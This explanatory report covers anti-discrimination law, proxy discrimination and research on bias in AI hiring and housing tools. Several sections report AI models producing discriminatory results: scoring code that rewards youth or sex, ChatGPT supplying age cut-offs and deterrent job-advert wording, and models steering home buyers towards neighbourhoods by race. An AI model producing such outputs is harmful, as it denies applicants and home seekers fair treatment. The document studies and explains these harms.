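# Discriminatory results prompted by users of AI systems, and the detection of proxy discrimination

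## What makes a decision discriminatory, and what is a proxy?

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and some others to turn people away because of traits such as race, sex or age. The ban applies whether they read the applications themselves or have an AI system do it. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications for one post could tell an AI assistant to leave out everyone over 50, to prefer recent graduates, or to find the people who will fit in with the team.

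All three requests can produce the same shortlist, with nobody over 50 on it. They differ in how much of the reason a person could see by reading the request.

Age is a *protected characteristic*, a trait on which the law forbids people to base certain decisions. The UK has a single list of nine, in the *Equality Act 2010*: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, being married or in a civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity. American federal law has a different list for each field. For employment, the part of the U.S. Code known as Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while a separate statute covers age, but only from 40 upwards. The housing list, in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* (part of the Fair Housing Act), adds disability and familial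 status but omits age. So an employer who tells an AI system to skip everyone over 50 may be breaking federal law, while the same instruction from a landlord may fall outside the Fair Housing Act.

The recruiter's first request is an *explicit exclusion*, a rule or request that names a protected characteristic as the reason for leaving people out, so anyone who reads it can see what it does.

The criterion "recent graduates" names no protected characteristic, but most people finish a degree in their twenties, so the year of graduation indicates roughly how old someone is. This makes the criterion a *proxy*, meaning one that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. The information is imperfect, since the criterion includes a woman who graduated last summer at 56 and excludes a 27-year-old who never went to university.

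A postcode is the textbook example of a proxy. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a hypothetical bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode tend to default. The system has no data on skin colour, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there still harms people of that origin. *Redlining* is an older version that needed no computer. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) describe it as denying services to residents of neighbourhoods that firms considered risky because of their racial or ethnic make-up.

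Suppose the recruiter wants nobody over 50 but types "recent graduates" to hide this. She is using an *intentional proxy*, a criterion that appears neutral but is chosen to target a protected group. A colleague might type an identical request because the job is a traineeship on a starter's salary. Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that discrimination by intentional proxy is harder to detect than open discrimination, and gave a hypothetical example based on the US retailer Target. Target reportedly scored customers on how likely they were to be pregnant, based on about 25 items in their shopping baskets, and used the score for marketing. An organisation that wanted to avoid pregnant women could use such a score too, and outsiders would not easily find out.

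The third request is odder, because "will fit in" is hardly a criterion until someone defines it. If the assistant compares applicants with the present team, and most of that team is under 35, then hobbies, turns of phrase and career paths can all act as proxies for age. The recruiter may not have thought about age at all. *Proxy discrimination* means disadvantaging a protected group by means of a proxy, whether or not anyone intended it, so her good faith does not exclude this case.

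### Treatment and impact

Lawyers divide these cases into two categories. The first is *disparate treatment*, the US term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Its near equivalent in UK and EU law is *direct discrimination*. The request to leave out everyone over 50 is a clear example.

*Disparate impact* is the US term for a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The near equivalent in the UK and the EU is *indirect discrimination*. Acas, the British workplace advice service, tells employers that this kind of discrimination does not have to be intentional. The "fit in" request is an example if it screens out older applicants, the recruiter did not intend this, and she cannot justify her method of selection.

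Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect affects which defences are available. Under Title VII, an employer can defend a disparate-impact claim by showing that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, but business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination. In the UK, an employer can defend an indirect discrimination claim by showing that the practice was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues describe a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more errors for some populations, and which argues that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe. That argument is generally not available for direct discrimination. Age is an exception in the UK, where the Equality Act lets an employer justify even direct age discrimination under the proportionate-means test, so a British recruiter's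 "nobody over 50" is very likely unlawful but not automatically so.

The US legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz classify an intentional proxy as disguised disparate treatment and an unintentional one as a kind of disparate impact. EU law does not require intent for direct discrimination, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, so some proxies count as direct discrimination there whatever the motive. In the United States, disparate impact has recently lost official support. The Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional, though the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

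### Being a proxy and being used as one

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reviewed earlier definitions of "proxy" and concluded that there is no single clear one, only a cluster of related concerns. He distinguishes two relationships that the word can describe. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" means that zip code and race go together in the world, which he calls capacity. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what one model does, which he calls use.

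A feature's capacity to act as a proxy comes in degrees, and many features have some. Tschantz mentions taste in music as a possible proxy for race, and warns that an auditor who searches widely enough could flag a great many features this way. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adopts an earlier distinction between simple proxies, where one feature is linked to the protected characteristic, and complex proxies, where a set of features is jointly linked to it. On a CV, the graduation year is a simple proxy for age. The number of past jobs, the software listed and the style of the covering letter might each reveal little about age but together reveal a good deal, so deleting the date of birth seldom conceals the applicant's age.

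A proxy's capacity to reveal a characteristic does not make a decision discriminatory unless the proxy affects the result. A collection of face photographs has plenty of capacity to reveal skin colour, as Weerts and colleagues observe, but a system built on those photographs does not necessarily use skin colour against anyone.

Prince and Schwarcz define "proxy discrimination" more narrowly, as cases where the proxy is useful *because of* its link to the protected characteristic. An insurer that uses membership of a patient support group to guess who carries the gene for Huntington's disease would qualify, since the gene itself drives the cost. Weerts and colleagues contrast this with a hiring system that scores applicants on vocabulary. If education widens vocabulary and also tends to weaken religious belief, the system will disadvantage religious applicants, even though vocabulary predicts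 qualifications because of its link to education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call that ordinary indirect discrimination. The distinction is real, but applying it requires knowing why the proxy is predictive, and someone who types "prefer recent graduates" into a chat window usually doesn't know. The wider definition, which covers both cases, therefore suits requests to AI systems better.

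### A request in ordinary language

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. The request a person types is the *prompt*. The model has usually already received a *system prompt*, which gives standing instructions from the organisation that runs the service, for example to stick to recruitment and keep answers short.

The recruiter is the *user*, the person who types the request. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system into use, which might be her employer or a firm that sells hiring software. The *developer* is the company that built the underlying model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe the instructions as a hierarchy. The developer's basic rules come first and nobody else can override them, the deployer adds its own within those limits, and the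 user's requests rank last. No party can see everything the others have asked for. The hierarchy describes how instructions should work, but when Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on such instructions, they found contradictory claims about what the instructions can achieve.

A *prompt-stage safeguard* is any measure that acts on the request or the immediate answer. It can be a line in the system prompt, a refusal by the model, a limit in the interface, or a *guardrail classifier*, which is a separate and usually smaller model that labels a request or an answer as acceptable or not.

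Before language models, people who wanted to select an audience or a set of applicants mostly chose from menus of options that someone had written. Some menus allowed discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how ProPublica journalists showed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude black, Hispanic and other "ethnic affinities" from seeing an advert. Because a menu is finite, outsiders can read all the options and the company can remove any of them. For example, the Dutch data protection authority found that advertisers on Facebook could target people by sexual preference, and Facebook, by the authority's account, changed its system so that they no longer could.

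A text box has no preset list of criteria from which any could be removed. The recruiter can type any criterion she can put into words, including ones that no product designer considered, and the model interprets it. If she types "recent", the model may take it to mean two years for one batch of applications and five for the next, and she may never learn which cut-off it used. The designer of a menu would have had to choose a cut-off and show it on the screen. Neumann and colleagues note that even small changes in wording, such as "must" instead of "should", can make a model behave differently.

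A finished shortlist does not show which reading the model applied. One way to find out is a *paired test*, which compares the results for two cases that are identical except for one signal of group membership. For the recruiter's assistant, the two cases could be copies of one CV with different graduation years.

### Where the law applies, and where it does not

Plenty of unfair sorting is legal. The rules bear hardest on jobs, housing, credit and insurance, and on advertising for these.

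In employment, discrimination law covers steps before the final rejection. Title VII also forbids an employer to classify applicants, on the grounds it covers, in any way that would tend to deprive them of opportunities, and a ranking by an AI assistant looks much like classification. The ranking may also be the decision in practice. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites the worry that people who lack the time or skill to check a computer's recommendation approve it without checking, and a recruiter who opens only the top 20 of her 400 files has rejected the other 380.

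The Fair Housing Act covers refusals to sell or rent, worse terms, and false statements that a home is unavailable. In housing, directing home seekers towards or away from areas because of a protected characteristic is called *steering*. An assistant that suggests neighbourhoods could steer people without refusing them anything.

The same Act covers loans for buying or improving a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, cover credit more widely. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to eliminate or narrow three parts of Regulation B.

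Insurance is a difficult case because the business depends on charging people differently according to risk. Weerts and colleagues suggest that because women tend to drive more safely than men, a model without data on sex or driving style might use part-time work, which is more common among women, as a proxy when predicting claims.

An offensive text is not in itself an unlawful decision. If the assistant answers the recruiter with a sneer about older workers, no applicant has yet lost anything. Zuiderveen Borgesius collected similar examples from before chatbots were widely used. In 2016, an image search for three black teenagers returned police mugshots, while the same search for white teenagers returned mostly happy pictures. Google's translation program made a doctor a man and a nurse a woman, although the Turkish text did not specify their sex. He notes that such output may influence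 what people believe, which is reason enough for concern, but it does not deny anyone a job or a flat. A politely worded shortlist with no one over 50 on it does deny people jobs, and a filter for offensive language would not detect it.

Advertisements are the exception, because their text alone can break the law. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act both forbid publishing a job or housing advert that indicates a preference based on the characteristics they list. For age, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Help wanted notices or advertisements* (2019) names specific phrases, including "young", "age 25 to 35" and "recent college graduate". An advert that contains such a term violates the age statute unless an exception applies. The rule still had the same wording in February 2026. Raymond Peeler, a lawyer at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces US workplace discrimination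 law, told Fortune (2014) that the agency considers such adverts illegal. He told AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, that the drafters listed the phrases because they expected them to deter older people from applying.

A Connecticut court took a different view under that state's law. Runkel, in *Employment law pop quiz #19*, describes a 55-year-old man who complained that Yale University and the insurer Travelers had advertised for recent graduates. The appeal court upheld a finding that the words did not express a preference for younger applicants. The man had argued that the adverts were unlawful in themselves, without proof of intent or effect, so the ruling does not settle whether a claim with such proof would succeed.

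The recruiter's second request is not an advert, because no applicant will read it. Whether it is lawful depends on why she typed it and who it removes from the 400.

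## How do users obtain discriminatory results from AI systems?

A recruiter, landlord or advertiser can get a discriminatory result from an AI system in several ways. Some products offer a filter on a protected characteristic, so the user only has to tick a box. Where there is no filter, she can type the exclusion herself, or type a neutral criterion that excludes mostly the same people. She can ask an open question, such as what age to hire, and accept whichever group the system names. Or she can ask for something that will sort people later, such as a job advertisement, a scoring rule or code.

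Because outsiders can inspect a menu, there is far more evidence about filters than about anything people type into a chat window.

### Facebook's advertising menu

Facebook's menu of ad-targeting options is the best-known case, and the company kept changing it under pressure. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) recounts how ProPublica's journalists exposed the "ethnic affinity" options in 2016 by buying housing adverts that used them to exclude people. Facebook inferred these affinities from what users did on the site, without asking their race, and offered them to advertisers.

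In November 2016, Facebook announced that advertisers could no longer filter audiences by ethnicity for housing, job or credit adverts, the Associated Press reported in *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). The change did not cover other adverts. Facebook had long argued that advertisers, not the company, were responsible for obeying civil rights law, and The Markup called its removal of targeting options piecemeal. Researchers and journalists kept finding housing, job and credit adverts that were clearly aimed at users of certain races.

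Newspapers had met the problem before, in adverts that people wrote in their own words. ProPublica's *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* describes how a program at the New York Times highlighted phrases in housing adverts such as "near churches" or "close to a country club", and staff then reviewed the advert before approving it. Both phrases are neutral descriptions of a location, but readers can also take them as hints about who is welcome there. Jespersen, who dealt with such adverts at the paper, said he had not seen one with "whites only" for a long time, but the paper still checked for code words.

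The next dispute about Facebook concerned *lookalike audiences*. An advertiser uploads a list of existing customers, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. The advertiser names no group, but if the customers are mostly white men in their thirties, the users Facebook finds may well be too. In March 2019 Facebook settled with several civil rights organisations. It agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, sex or postcode, and to give them a modified lookalike tool that ignored such data.

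Another dispute concerned *ad delivery*, Facebook's choice of which eligible users see an advert. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in 2019 that job and housing adverts could reach audiences skewed by race and sex even when the advertiser had targeted a broad public. In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing case with the US Justice Department. Meta agreed to drop the modified lookalike tool and to build a system that narrows the gap, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who see it. The settlement was due to expire in June 2026. After it expires, Meta can choose whether to keep the system, unless someone brings a new case.

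Each change left less evidence for outsiders to examine. If an advertiser excluded an ethnic affinity group in 2016, there was a record of the exclusion. If an advertiser uploaded a customer list, the record showed only that list, and if an advertiser targeted everybody, the record contained nothing to object to.

### Filters in recruitment software

Nearly seven years after Facebook's announcement, British auditors began to find the same kind of control in recruitment software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited consenting developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Some tools searched databases for possible candidates. Others scored CVs and written answers, or assessed people through games and video interviews. The auditors reviewed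 policies, interviewed staff and examined design documents and system specifications.

Some tools had a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The ICO did not say how many tools had this function, but it described one provider that had built a large database of profiles from public job-networking sites and data vendors. The provider inferred each person's sex and ethnicity from their name and other profile details. Providers usually make such inferences to check their tools for bias, but this one let recruiters use them to include or exclude demographic groups from the list of suggested candidates. The ICO thought this was unlikely to be fair or to have a lawful basis. The provider had never tested its search tool for bias itself, and an outside firm had tested it only with artificial data.

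Recruiters who used such a filter may not have meant any harm. Some tools in the audit also inferred sex, ethnicity or age, but to find candidates who would make a workforce more diverse. However, recruiters can use the same kind of control to add women to a list or to remove them, and the software cannot detect which use they would have to justify.

Several providers monitored bias by guessing candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from a name alone, and could do so reliably only in very broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". They could not estimate disability, religion or sexual orientation at all, so their monitoring left those out. Most could not show that the guesses were accurate enough for the monitoring to work, and the ICO warned of a significant risk that bias would get into a tool undetected. Candidates often did not know about these guesses. UK law treats inferred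 ethnicity as *special category data*, which requires extra legal justification that providers did not always have. The ICO advised asking candidates directly, in an optional survey after the recruitment process.

Software's guess about a characteristic based on someone's name could be too unreliable for detecting discrimination but still accurate enough to discriminate with. When the guess is wrong, a filter that relies on it can remove someone for a characteristic they don't have.

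Another finding was that several providers wrongly called themselves *processors*, which under data protection law follow the instructions of a *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Some tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts. In one case the provider's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiter's policy, which referred them back. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), similarly complained that AI developers in general have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. Facebook had taken much the same position towards its advertisers as these providers took towards recruiters.

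The ICO also found tools that collected far more personal information than they needed, and databases that providers meant to keep indefinitely. One provider had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". But many providers monitored accuracy and bias. They usually compared the rates at which the tool selected different groups, and could generally show that they had acted on what they found.

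The auditors issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the other 3% in part. The ICO (2024) said in a press statement that it had confirmed that the organisations had implemented its recommended actions. According to the audit report, which is worded more cautiously, the ICO followed up with certain organisations where significant risks remained and confirmed that they had worked towards implementing the recommendations.

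The audit did not cover generative AI, including chatbots and tools that draft job adverts, so it provides no evidence about recruiters who paste CVs into a general-purpose assistant.

### What the regulator has published in 2026

In March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report based on conversations between March 2025 and January 2026 with more than 30 employers who volunteered to take part. Its main conclusion was that many of them were probably letting software make decisions with no meaningful human involvement, often without realising it.

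Only a few organisations regularly checked outcomes for bias, according to the *Key findings* of the ICO's report. A case study in the chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer whose chat-based assessment gives each candidate a green, amber or red score. The ICO found no evidence that the employer periodically checked the scores for bias or tracked how often candidates with red scores got a job.

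Some employers switched off functions that hiring managers did not need, so that managers saw only relevant information about each candidate. The ICO also saw no evidence of hiring managers using unapproved tools. This is weak reassurance, because employers volunteered the information and may not know what their managers type into free chatbots.

Alongside the report, the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions and said that 16 organisations had committed to improve their practices (*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe later advised employers not to wait for the final guidance (*AI and recruitment*).

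In October 2026 the ICO secured data protection improvements from ten large AI developers, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them. The companies promised to explain more clearly how they use personal information in training and to give people better ways to exercise their rights. At the same time, the ICO called for evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. The developers' commitments concern the data that goes into a model and do not address a recruiter who asks the model to exclude people.

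### Typed instructions and scoring code

The evidence on typed instructions comes from experiments. According to *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), earlier researchers tested models by asking for code that would pick out people by a derogatory description, but current models usually reject such openly offensive prompts.

The researchers' own requests named a protected characteristic but contained no insults. They gave each model a sample function, a short piece of code that scores an applicant on relevant qualities such as medical knowledge. They then asked for a similar function for another occupation, and included sex, race or age among the facts listed about each applicant. A model could write a function that ignored the characteristic or one that gave points for it. The researchers ran this test on 11 models with 540 occupations, and did the same for university admissions and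 priority in medical treatment.

The first measure, the "refusal rate", is the share of answers in which the code left the characteristic out. The name is misleading because a model could write a complete, working function and still count as refusing. The second measure is how evenly the code treats the groups when it does use the characteristic. If *p* is each group's share of the points and *n* is the number of groups, the score is −Σ *p* log *p* divided by log *n*. It equals 1 when all groups get the same points and 0 when one group gets them all. The averages across the 11 models were as follows.

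| Decision | Characteristic | Left out of the code | Evenness when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Sex | 80% | 0.47 |
| Hiring | Race | 87% | 0.64 |
| Hiring | Age | 81% | 0.14 |
| Admissions | Sex | 56% | 0.33 |
| Admissions | Race | 91% | 0.84 |
| Admissions | Parents' degree | 77% | 0.22 |
| Admissions | Parents' income | 64% | 0.12 |
| Medical treatment | Sex | 63% | 0.39 |
| Medical treatment | Race | 77% | 0.39 |

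Models left age out of hiring code about as often as they left out sex, but when a model included age, its code nearly always favoured the same age group, which for most models was the young. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, omitted age from 92% of its hiring functions and scored only 0.05 for evenness on the rest.

Du and colleagues also combine the two measures into a single "FairScore", which is high if a model does well on either. Hiring by age scores 0.84, almost the same as hiring by sex at 0.86. The combined score hides the problem, because an employer needs only one scoring function, and if it happens to reward youth, it will do so in every application.

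The models did not always favour the group that a stereotype would favour. Most gave women extra points in hiring, and some of the code from the GPT models gave promoting gender diversity as the reason. A British or American employer who ran such code would still be scoring applicants by sex.

The models did worse when the researchers asked for test cases, the invented examples used to check that code works. The function scored a trait such as leadership or sympathy, and the model had to invent people, including their sex, who would score well. Depending on the topic, the models left sex out of only 23% to 48% of answers. They tended to make the leaders men and the sympathetic people women. A standing instruction to be fair and not to write biased code had mixed effects. On traits stereotyped as female, it raised Llama 2's FairScore from 0.66 to 1.00 and lowered Llama 3's from 0.61 to 0.49.

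These refusal rates are weak evidence about current models, because the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also counted a characteristic only when it appeared by name in the code. A function that gave points for a recent graduation date would have been counted as a refusal, so the experiment could not detect proxies.

A request to exclude a group from a shortlist affects one batch of applicants, but a scoring function written to do the same runs on every later batch, for colleagues who never saw the original request. Code is easier to check, though, because anyone who reads it can see a line that gives three points to applicants under 35, while a chatbot can rank applicants without showing its criteria.

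### Open questions and job adverts

A user can also let the system choose the group. Alysia Blackham, a professor at the University of Melbourne, told ChatGPT that she was an employer in the tech industry who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and asked what age group to employ (Blackham, 2026, *Over 45 and looking for a job?*). ChatGPT suggested early-career professionals aged 21 to 30 and mid-career professionals aged 30 to 45, and did not mention anyone older.

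Her question raised the subject of age, but she had not said which ages she wanted, and "enthusiasm and new ideas" relate to age only if one believes the stereotype. ChatGPT supplied the cut-off, so an employer who followed its advice would have an explicit age exclusion that no person had thought of.

This was one researcher's trial and should not carry much weight. When Blackham repeated the question some months later, ChatGPT answered "30s–50s", a range that includes many people the first answer left out but drops those in their twenties. ChatGPT named an age range both times, and Blackham rightly notes that both answers had a distinct cut-off, but two answers cannot establish where ChatGPT usually puts it.

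ChatGPT also offered to draft a job advert that would attract such a candidate. The draft contained the phrases "fail fast", "fast-moving" and "a fresh perspective", which Blackham reads as signals that older workers should not bother applying. None of these phrases is among the examples in the US rule on age in job adverts, so a check against that list would pass the advert. The New York Times had a person read the housing adverts that its program flagged, but an employer who pastes a draft straight onto a jobs site skips that kind of review. If the advert does put older people off, they will be missing from the applications, and reviewing those applications fairly will not correct this.

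Whether Blackham's phrases really deter older applicants is a separate question, which her trial did not test.

### How often this happens

Nobody seems to know how often real users ask for discriminatory results. According to surveys that Blackham cites, about 58% of workers worldwide regularly use AI at work, mostly through free online tools, but the surveys do not show what those workers ask for. The researchers wrote the prompts in *FairCoder* themselves. The ICO's audit examined products, and its 2026 report on employers did not cover outcomes for job applicants.

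The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often users obtain discriminatory results from AI systems. Blackham's best estimate is that older workers in Australia pursue fewer than 0.09% of potential age discrimination complaints, and she adds that it can be even harder to tell when AI discriminates. A rejected applicant doesn't see the recruiter's prompt. The companies that run the chatbots are better placed to count cases because the requests pass through their systems, but they still couldn't tell from a log why a recruiter typed "recent graduates".

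## Can a neutral request produce a discriminatory result?

Suppose the recruiter asks her assistant only to rank the 400 applicants by how well they match the job description. She hasn't named a group or chosen a proxy. The ranking can still be discriminatory, because the model processes everything in each file, including names, phrasing and what applicants say about themselves, and any of it may affect the result. Researchers usually look for this with paired tests.

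### Names and stated characteristics

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of invented job candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. For each candidate, they gave the model a real American advert for an entry-level job and told it to answer yes or no on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

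The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396, it accepted only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the black-named candidate 443 times. Chance alone would have split these pairs almost evenly. The white-named candidates' lead was 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In an earlier field experiment, researchers sent invented applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

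None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured black names, by 0.6 to 3 points. Two more leaned the same way, but too slightly to rule out chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

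Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations, and think changes in training after 2023 probably caused it. But their audit includes only one model from the older generation. The results for OpenAI's later models also suggest a return towards neutrality more than a lasting reversal. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference on race or sex.

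Another large audit, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), used 332,044 real job adverts and tested whether several mid-sized open-source models would pick an equally qualified man or woman for the interview. Most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. The two audits used different models and different questions, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

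### What alignment training changes

After a model has learned from ordinary text, *alignment training* teaches it to follow instructions and conform to human norms. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 models with this training and nine without it on invented candidates for 177 occupations. They explicitly stated each candidate's race, sex and disability status.

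The models with alignment training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. These are relative differences, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Human employers in earlier experiments gave black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer, while women got 4% more. The models therefore reversed the employers' bias on race, showed less bias against disabled candidates and preferred women more strongly.

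Wang and colleagues compared ten models with and without alignment training to isolate its effect. The training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting points were small. The figures imply that the models chose women less than 3% more often than men before the training.

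Alignment training also increased the weight that the models gave to qualifications, by 235% to 352%. Without it, they had barely responded to qualifications. Part of the amplification may therefore come from the models responding more strongly to everything in an application. The effects of race and sex grew somewhat more than the effect of qualifications, while the disability penalty grew less. Disability therefore seems to matter less relative to qualifications after alignment training, even though the penalty itself is larger.

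To find out why the same training helped two groups and harmed a third, Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose data is fully open. Each of the three characteristics appeared in about 5% of the safety examples, but examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race, and 34% rarer than for sex. This shortage is a plausible explanation, though the evidence is a correlation in one family's data. The researchers also point out that the norms differ, since the usual rule on race and sex is to ignore the characteristic, whereas disability law also requires employers to make adjustments.

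The direction of discrimination can even change within one model. After alignment training, the models gave women, black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, but penalised all three groups more when an application showed no work experience.

A model can be biased against any group, including those that employers have usually favoured, and Title VII's ban on race and sex discrimination protects everyone. If a model rejects a white man because of his name, he has the same protection as a black woman in his position. An employer cannot defend a model that favours women by pointing out that other employers favour men.

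### Averages and individual jobs

A model can look fair on average and still be biased for a particular job. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports on an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations. Overall, men's and women's screening scores were nearly equal, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a similar pattern in their job adverts.

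An average can also conceal differences in how a model weighs candidates' qualifications. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested a model on synthetic data based on real profiles from a European freelance marketplace. The model showed little average discrimination against minority groups, but gave skills and experience different weight depending on the candidate's demographic group.

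The same problem appears in real hiring data, though it involves an older kind of software than chatbots. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier research had pooled a vendor's data and found little harm to any group. This study examined each position separately and found that 25.87% of applications from black applicants, and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the algorithm's results had an adverse impact on their group by the standards of US employment law.

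Employers who use different models may not avoid the problem either, because the models can share biases. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), researchers asked language models to choose whom to interview and varied the candidates' demographic traits. The paper estimates that shared biases would lead to systemic exclusion from the labour market at rates between 12.2% and 21.7%, depending on the demographic group. Discrimination by human employers, however, varies widely between firms, so an applicant rejected by one may do better at another.

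### Wording, order and the form of the question

Removing the name from a CV does not remove every sign of the candidate's gender. In the experiment that Bot Mutiny describes, researchers deleted direct references to gender from the CVs, then trained a program to guess the gender they had assigned to each candidate, which it did correctly 81% of the time. AI models had written the CVs, so this figure does not show how much a real applicant's own writing reveals.

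Models also react to wording that has nothing to do with the candidate. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves to CVs by people or other models, even when the content is equally good. The rate of self-preference over human-written CVs ranged from 68% to 92%. No law protects people who write their own CVs, but if older applicants, for example, use chatbots less, the preference would disadvantage them without any reference to age.

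The order of the candidates matters too. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between candidates with identical qualifications. All six favoured whoever came first. With the effect of order averaged out, the models leaned towards the candidate from the more disadvantaged group. The researchers warn that a test that always lists the same group first can get the direction of a model's bias wrong. The recruiter's software might list applicants alphabetically, and since surnames differ between ethnic groups, the order could become a weak proxy for ethnicity.

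Bhargava and colleagues mainly studied the difference between asking who is *likely* to be picked and who *should* be picked. In one of their examples, two equally qualified people of different races compete for an interview as a field technician. Claude Opus 4.6 named the white candidate when asked who was likely to get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5 declined to choose between them in either case. Claude's first answer is defensible as an answer to the question, and the second may be too. The danger is that a recruiter asks which applicants a client would probably hire, receives a forecast of the client's prejudice and uses it as a shortlist.

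### Housing searches and what users say about themselves

When people ask for advice on their own behalf, a model's answer can also depend on the information it has about them. For example, its advice on negotiating a salary may depend on the user's gender (Broderick, 2026, *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice*). The equivalent problem in housing is steering, which can start when a buyer mentions her race in passing while asking where to look for a home.

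Liu and colleagues carried out the first audit of this kind in 2024, on GPT-4. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. GPT-4 consistently directed black and white users to neighbourhoods where their own group was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. Its recommendations to users who did not state their race were closest to those it gave white users. It often suggested areas with fewer opportunities to people who paid their rent with federal housing vouchers.

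Samad and colleagues, some of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, extended the audit to seven models and four cities: Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The buyer identified as black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. The simplest version of the prompt included only this information and the city. The second added one of four sets of preferences. Two sets were mostly practical, such as the number of bedrooms or the length of the commute, and two also included vaguer wishes such as "safety", "walkability" or "community". The third version also invited the model to infer the buyer's priorities and act on them. Each answer recommended five postcodes, and the researchers repeated every combination 20 times.

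They then calculated how often a model recommended each postcode to each kind of buyer, and correlated this with the share of the postcode's residents who belonged to the buyer's group. The correlation is positive if, for example, a model recommends a postcode to black buyers more often the more black residents it has. The researchers count a statistically significant positive correlation as steering.

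Even in the simplest version, some models steered black and white buyers towards areas dominated by their own group in all four cities, and Hispanic buyers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. The researchers counted a combination of city and group if just one of the seven models did this. That is a lenient threshold, but the pattern appeared in nearly every combination.

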